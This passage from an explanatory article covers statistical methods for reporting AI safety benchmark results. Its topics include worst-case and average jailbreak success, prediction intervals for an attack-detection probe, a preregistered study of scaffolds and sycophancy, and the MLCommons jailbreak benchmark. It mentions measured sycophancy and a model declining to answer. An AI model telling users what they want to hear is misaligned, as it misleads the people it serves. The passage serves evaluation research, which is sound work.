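| Reader's question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How many attacks will succeed in ordinary use? | The average, weighted by how common each kind of attack is |
| How often will an attacker succeed who can choose the attack? | The worst result |
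| What might happen with a kind of attack that nobody has tested? | The prediction interval |
| How much legitimate work will the defence disrupt? | The cost to harmless use |

If 90% of the attacks on a company resemble Benchmark A and 10% resemble Benchmark E, about 8% will succeed (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 48%). An attacker who knows what works will use only the second kind and succeed 48% of the time. Even that may be too low, because an attacker can adapt or find an attack the benchmarks left out. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

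Worst results are comparable only when they come from the same benchmarks. The worst of ten results is usually worse than the worst of two, just as the best of ten is usually better than the best of two. A group that runs more benchmarks will therefore tend to report a more alarming worst result than a group that runs fewer.

An average can hide extremes within a single benchmark too. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models rated for bias from 0 to 10. One scores 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, while the other scores 5 on every prompt. Both average 5, so the paper uses the share of answers beyond a threshold instead.

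### The prediction interval

Fomin's probe caught 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8% of the attacks in six all-harmful datasets, each of which was absent from its training data. The mean is 73.2% and the standard deviation is 21.2 points. An operator who expects attacks unlike any of the six needs to know how the probe might do on a seventh dataset. A 95% prediction interval estimates this:

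m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of datasets. The 1 under the root allows for the new dataset's own distance from the true average, and 1/n allows for error in estimating that average. If the standard deviation were known exactly, t would be 1.96. With only six results to estimate it from, t rises to 2.57. The interval is then

73.2 ± 2.57 × 21.2 × 1.08 = 73.2 ± 58.8

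or from about 14% to 132%. Since no detector can catch more than 100% of attacks, the interval runs from 14% to the ceiling.

The confidence interval for the average, m ± t × s/√n, is much narrower, at 51% to 95%. It describes uncertainty about the probe's average over many such datasets, and a reader who mistakes it for a forecast for a new dataset will be overconfident. With 20 datasets and the same standard deviation, the margin on the average would shrink from 22 points to 10, but the margin on a new dataset would shrink only from 59 to 45. The margin on a new dataset could never fall below about 41, because the datasets differ.

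The formula doesn't suit percentages well. It gives an impossible upper limit here because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while results near 100% can fall much further than they can rise. One remedy is to convert each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, then calculate the interval and convert it back. This gives a range from 4% to 99.8%. The lower limit moves by ten points, and six results are too few to show which version is better.

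A simpler check doesn't assume a bell curve. If the new dataset is the same kind of dataset as the other six, the probe's result on it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven. So there is a one in seven chance that the probe catches less than 42.8% on it, its lowest rate on the other six.

All of these calculations assume that the new dataset is comparable to the old ones. They say nothing about an adaptive attack.

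### A preregistered study

The scaffolding study was preregistered, which means its author recorded the predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data. Researchers often do this for trials in medicine, the field the author came from. The study tested six leading models as of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four safety benchmarks. It ran each model on every benchmark both directly and inside each of three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies). This produced 62,808 observations, which the author analysed in 384 ways to see whether the conclusions depended on the method of analysis.

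One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All three scaffolds seemed to help a little, raising the average share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But one of them, map-reduce, made some models less sycophantic and others more so.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, used directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
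| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A company using Opus that relied on the average would have adopted a scaffold that made its product considerably worse. Another scaffold passed a formal test of whether its average effect stayed within two points of zero, but the author calls that result misleading because the average concealed differences.

Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, apparently because it divides a task into parts and those parts almost never included the multiple-choice options. Restoring the options reversed 40% to 89% of the loss. A second preregistered experiment gave five models the same questions with and without answer options.

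| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% safe | 53.3% safe |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% safe | 99.2% safe |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% safe | 85.0% safe |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% correct | 76.0% correct |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% correct | 76.2% correct |

Lenient open-ended scoring probably doesn't explain the first three rows, because it should have raised the two controls as well. On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst model also shrank, from 8.4 points to under 2.5, so a developer could make the models look different or nearly identical by choosing the format. The author found no major model card that stated which format the developer had used.

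The choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.4%. The author estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, got 0.000, and concluded that separate reporting is "a mathematical necessity". That goes too far. With only four benchmarks and six models, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from 0 to 0.752, so a combined score could be useless or fairly reliable.

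Three of the author's five predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong, and the preregistration made this hard to hide. The preregistration did not protect against mistakes in the software. An error in the program that read the answers created a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark, which the author found only by checking answers by hand. The author also built the software with the help of Opus 4.6, which then received the highest safety scores. The main conclusions hold when Opus is left out, but the author says the best check would be a replication using software built with a different model.

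### Correcting for selection afterwards

Most papers aren't preregistered, so readers may want to correct for selection after publication. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) examines three ways to do this.

Requiring results on more datasets doesn't prevent selective reporting if researchers can choose those datasets from a still larger pool. Suppose a method has no average effect, and researchers report the best third of their results. The reported results will average about one standard deviation above zero, whether there are 5 or 20 of them. But the average needed for significance at the 5% level falls from 0.74 standard deviations with 5 datasets to 0.37 with 20. Reporting more datasets therefore makes it easier to support the false claim that the method works.

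A second approach is for readers to assume that the authors reported the best of everything they tried, and ask whether the results would still be surprising. Readers have to guess how many datasets the authors tried. This stricter test is also harder to pass for authors who reported everything. If readers assume that ten results are the best of 30, a group that tested only ten needs an average gain of more than one standard deviation to pass, while the ordinary test requires 0.52.

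Komiyama and Maehara prefer to have someone else, whom they call an inspector, test the method on randomly chosen datasets. The inspector compares the two averages:

z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/P + 1/I)

P is the number of datasets the author used, and I is the number the inspector used. The results are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A large z suggests the published datasets were unusually favourable. The author must also claim at least a minimum gain, because the inspector could not detect a tiny exaggeration.

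Komiyama and Maehara tried this with two standard algorithms on 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression. The researchers then picked the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, and on those it appeared to be the better algorithm, with a p-value of 0.0026. If the algorithms were equally good, a result this strong would arise by chance about once in 385 tries. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

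This was an extreme case, since the authors chose 5 datasets from 66 to reverse the true order. Milder selection is much harder to catch. Suppose a group reports the best five of ten results for a method with no average effect. By a rough calculation under the same assumptions, an inspector with five new datasets would notice only about 30% of the time, and would wrongly accuse about 5% of honest groups.

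Inspection also requires a pool of comparable datasets. For safety claims, a catalogue such as SafetyPrompts could supply one, but the inspector would have to exclude datasets that don't test the claim, which creates another opportunity for selection.

### Averages over the wrong benchmarks

Reporting every benchmark helps only if the benchmarks measure what the claim is about. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) studied methods that stop classifiers from learning shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by the background of the photograph. Researchers score these methods by the classifier's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. In published results for 22 methods, the best method on the Waterbirds benchmark was the second worst on the NICO++ benchmark.

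Bell and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a benchmark is valid for this purpose:

- A classifier with ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, or the methods have nothing to fix.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with others on which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the last test they needed a measure of that difficulty:

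K = log (likelihood under the corrected model / likelihood under the ordinary model)

The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group. The corrected model is trained with extra weight on small groups, which discourages the shortcut. A high K means the shortcut does a lot of harm.

The benchmark ImageNetBG failed all three tests. Ordinary classifiers did almost equally well on all its groups, so including it in an average adds a score that has little to do with shortcuts. Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. For example, no defence could improve GPT-4o's results on the three persona attacks that never worked on it.

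Bell and colleagues then imagined a practitioner with a new dataset who must choose a method from existing results. The practitioner could pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the best average over valid ones, or the best score on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to the new dataset's. The table shows the chosen method's accuracy on the worst group.

| New dataset | Chosen by all benchmarks | Chosen by valid benchmarks | Chosen by closest benchmark |
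|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| CMNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Metashift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The closest benchmark gave the best choice, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But it did badly on Metashift, and that failure alone put it half a point behind the valid benchmarks on average. Most of the other differences are small. The results support dropping invalid benchmarks more clearly than relying on the closest one. An operator who knows what attacks to expect should give the closest benchmark extra weight and still check the others for a failure like the one on Metashift.

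Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can disagree. Berrayana and colleagues used three common methods to rank five models for nationality bias, with the same list of nationalities each time. Llama-3.1-8B came last on BBQ, second according to a language-model judge and third on a test that compared the sentiment of answers about different nationalities. One reason seems to be that Llama often declined to answer, which BBQ counts as an error when the text supports an answer. The judge, a larger Llama model that was also one of the five ranked, may also have favoured it. An average of the three ranks would put Llama in the middle and hide the fact that the tests treat caution differently.

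### Larger suites

A long list of benchmarks can still test mostly the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' review, 68% of safety benchmarks used isolated, single-turn exchanges. If a group chose ten at random, about seven would be single-turn, and the group might conclude that a defence works broadly without learning much about how it performs in long conversations.

More benchmarks also take more work to set up, but they don't always require more prompts. Suppose a defence's true attack success rate averages 30% and varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 17 points, as in the invented example. If a group can run 1,000 prompts and divides them between two benchmarks, its estimate of the average will typically be off by about 12 points. If it divides them among ten, the error falls to about 6. But each benchmark then has only 100 prompts, so the worst result will depend more on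 chance. Adaptive attacks are a harder case, because each one may take an expert days of work.

### What MLCommons fixes in advance

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has released a jailbreak benchmark that sets most of its choices by written rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes them.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | The most downloaded eligible open-weight chat models in one hosting catalogue, with at most one per company in each of two size classes |
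| Attacks | At least one from each of eight categories, from published research and other existing reports |
| Harmful requests | 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, chosen by screening on 12 models and then by two people |
| Comparison | The same requests with and without a jailbreak, with the same settings |
| Grades | Fixed bands, mostly relative to the rate of one reference model |

Readers can recognise departures from these rules only because the rules were written down. The team lost two of the ten selected models because the hosting service changed, and excluded one of the twelve attacks because the automated judge could not handle it. It also discovered too late that one attack had used a tested model to write its prompts, which broke the team's own rules. It disclosed this and estimated the effect.

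Across eight models, jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, but this average hides large differences between models. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without them, possibly because they didn't understand the disguised requests. The effect also varied by type of harm. The share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content.

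The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. When the team compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, even if all were safe. It flagged about half that many under attack, so its error rate on safe responses must have been lower in the main test than in the comparison. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. MLCommons warns against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

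MLCommons only partly follows the third step of the procedure. It withholds the names of the attacks so that developers can't tune their models against them. It also doesn't publish each model's results by kind of harm or attack, saying that it can't yet give reliable margins of error for such detailed results. It keeps the full records for authorised reviewers. These are good reasons, but a company choosing a model can't see that model's worst results.

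### What benchmark developers say

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies. The interviewees hoped that benchmarks would measure progress, compare companies and hold model developers accountable, but they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on attack exercises, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep up to date.

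Some of the five developers doubted that the scores meant much. One thought companies often promoted safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that the benchmarks could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. They also said that a benchmark loses value with age, as its questions leak into training data or every model comes to pass it. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. Only he regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of incentive. One developer had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone was using it.

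These accounts point to a risk in fixing the list of benchmarks in advance, though they come from only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, who can't represent the whole field. If nobody maintains the benchmarks, a group can follow the procedure and publish complete results from tests that are no longer very informative. Li, Tang and colleagues recommend shared standards for when to update or retire a benchmark, and suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on which benchmarks are in use.
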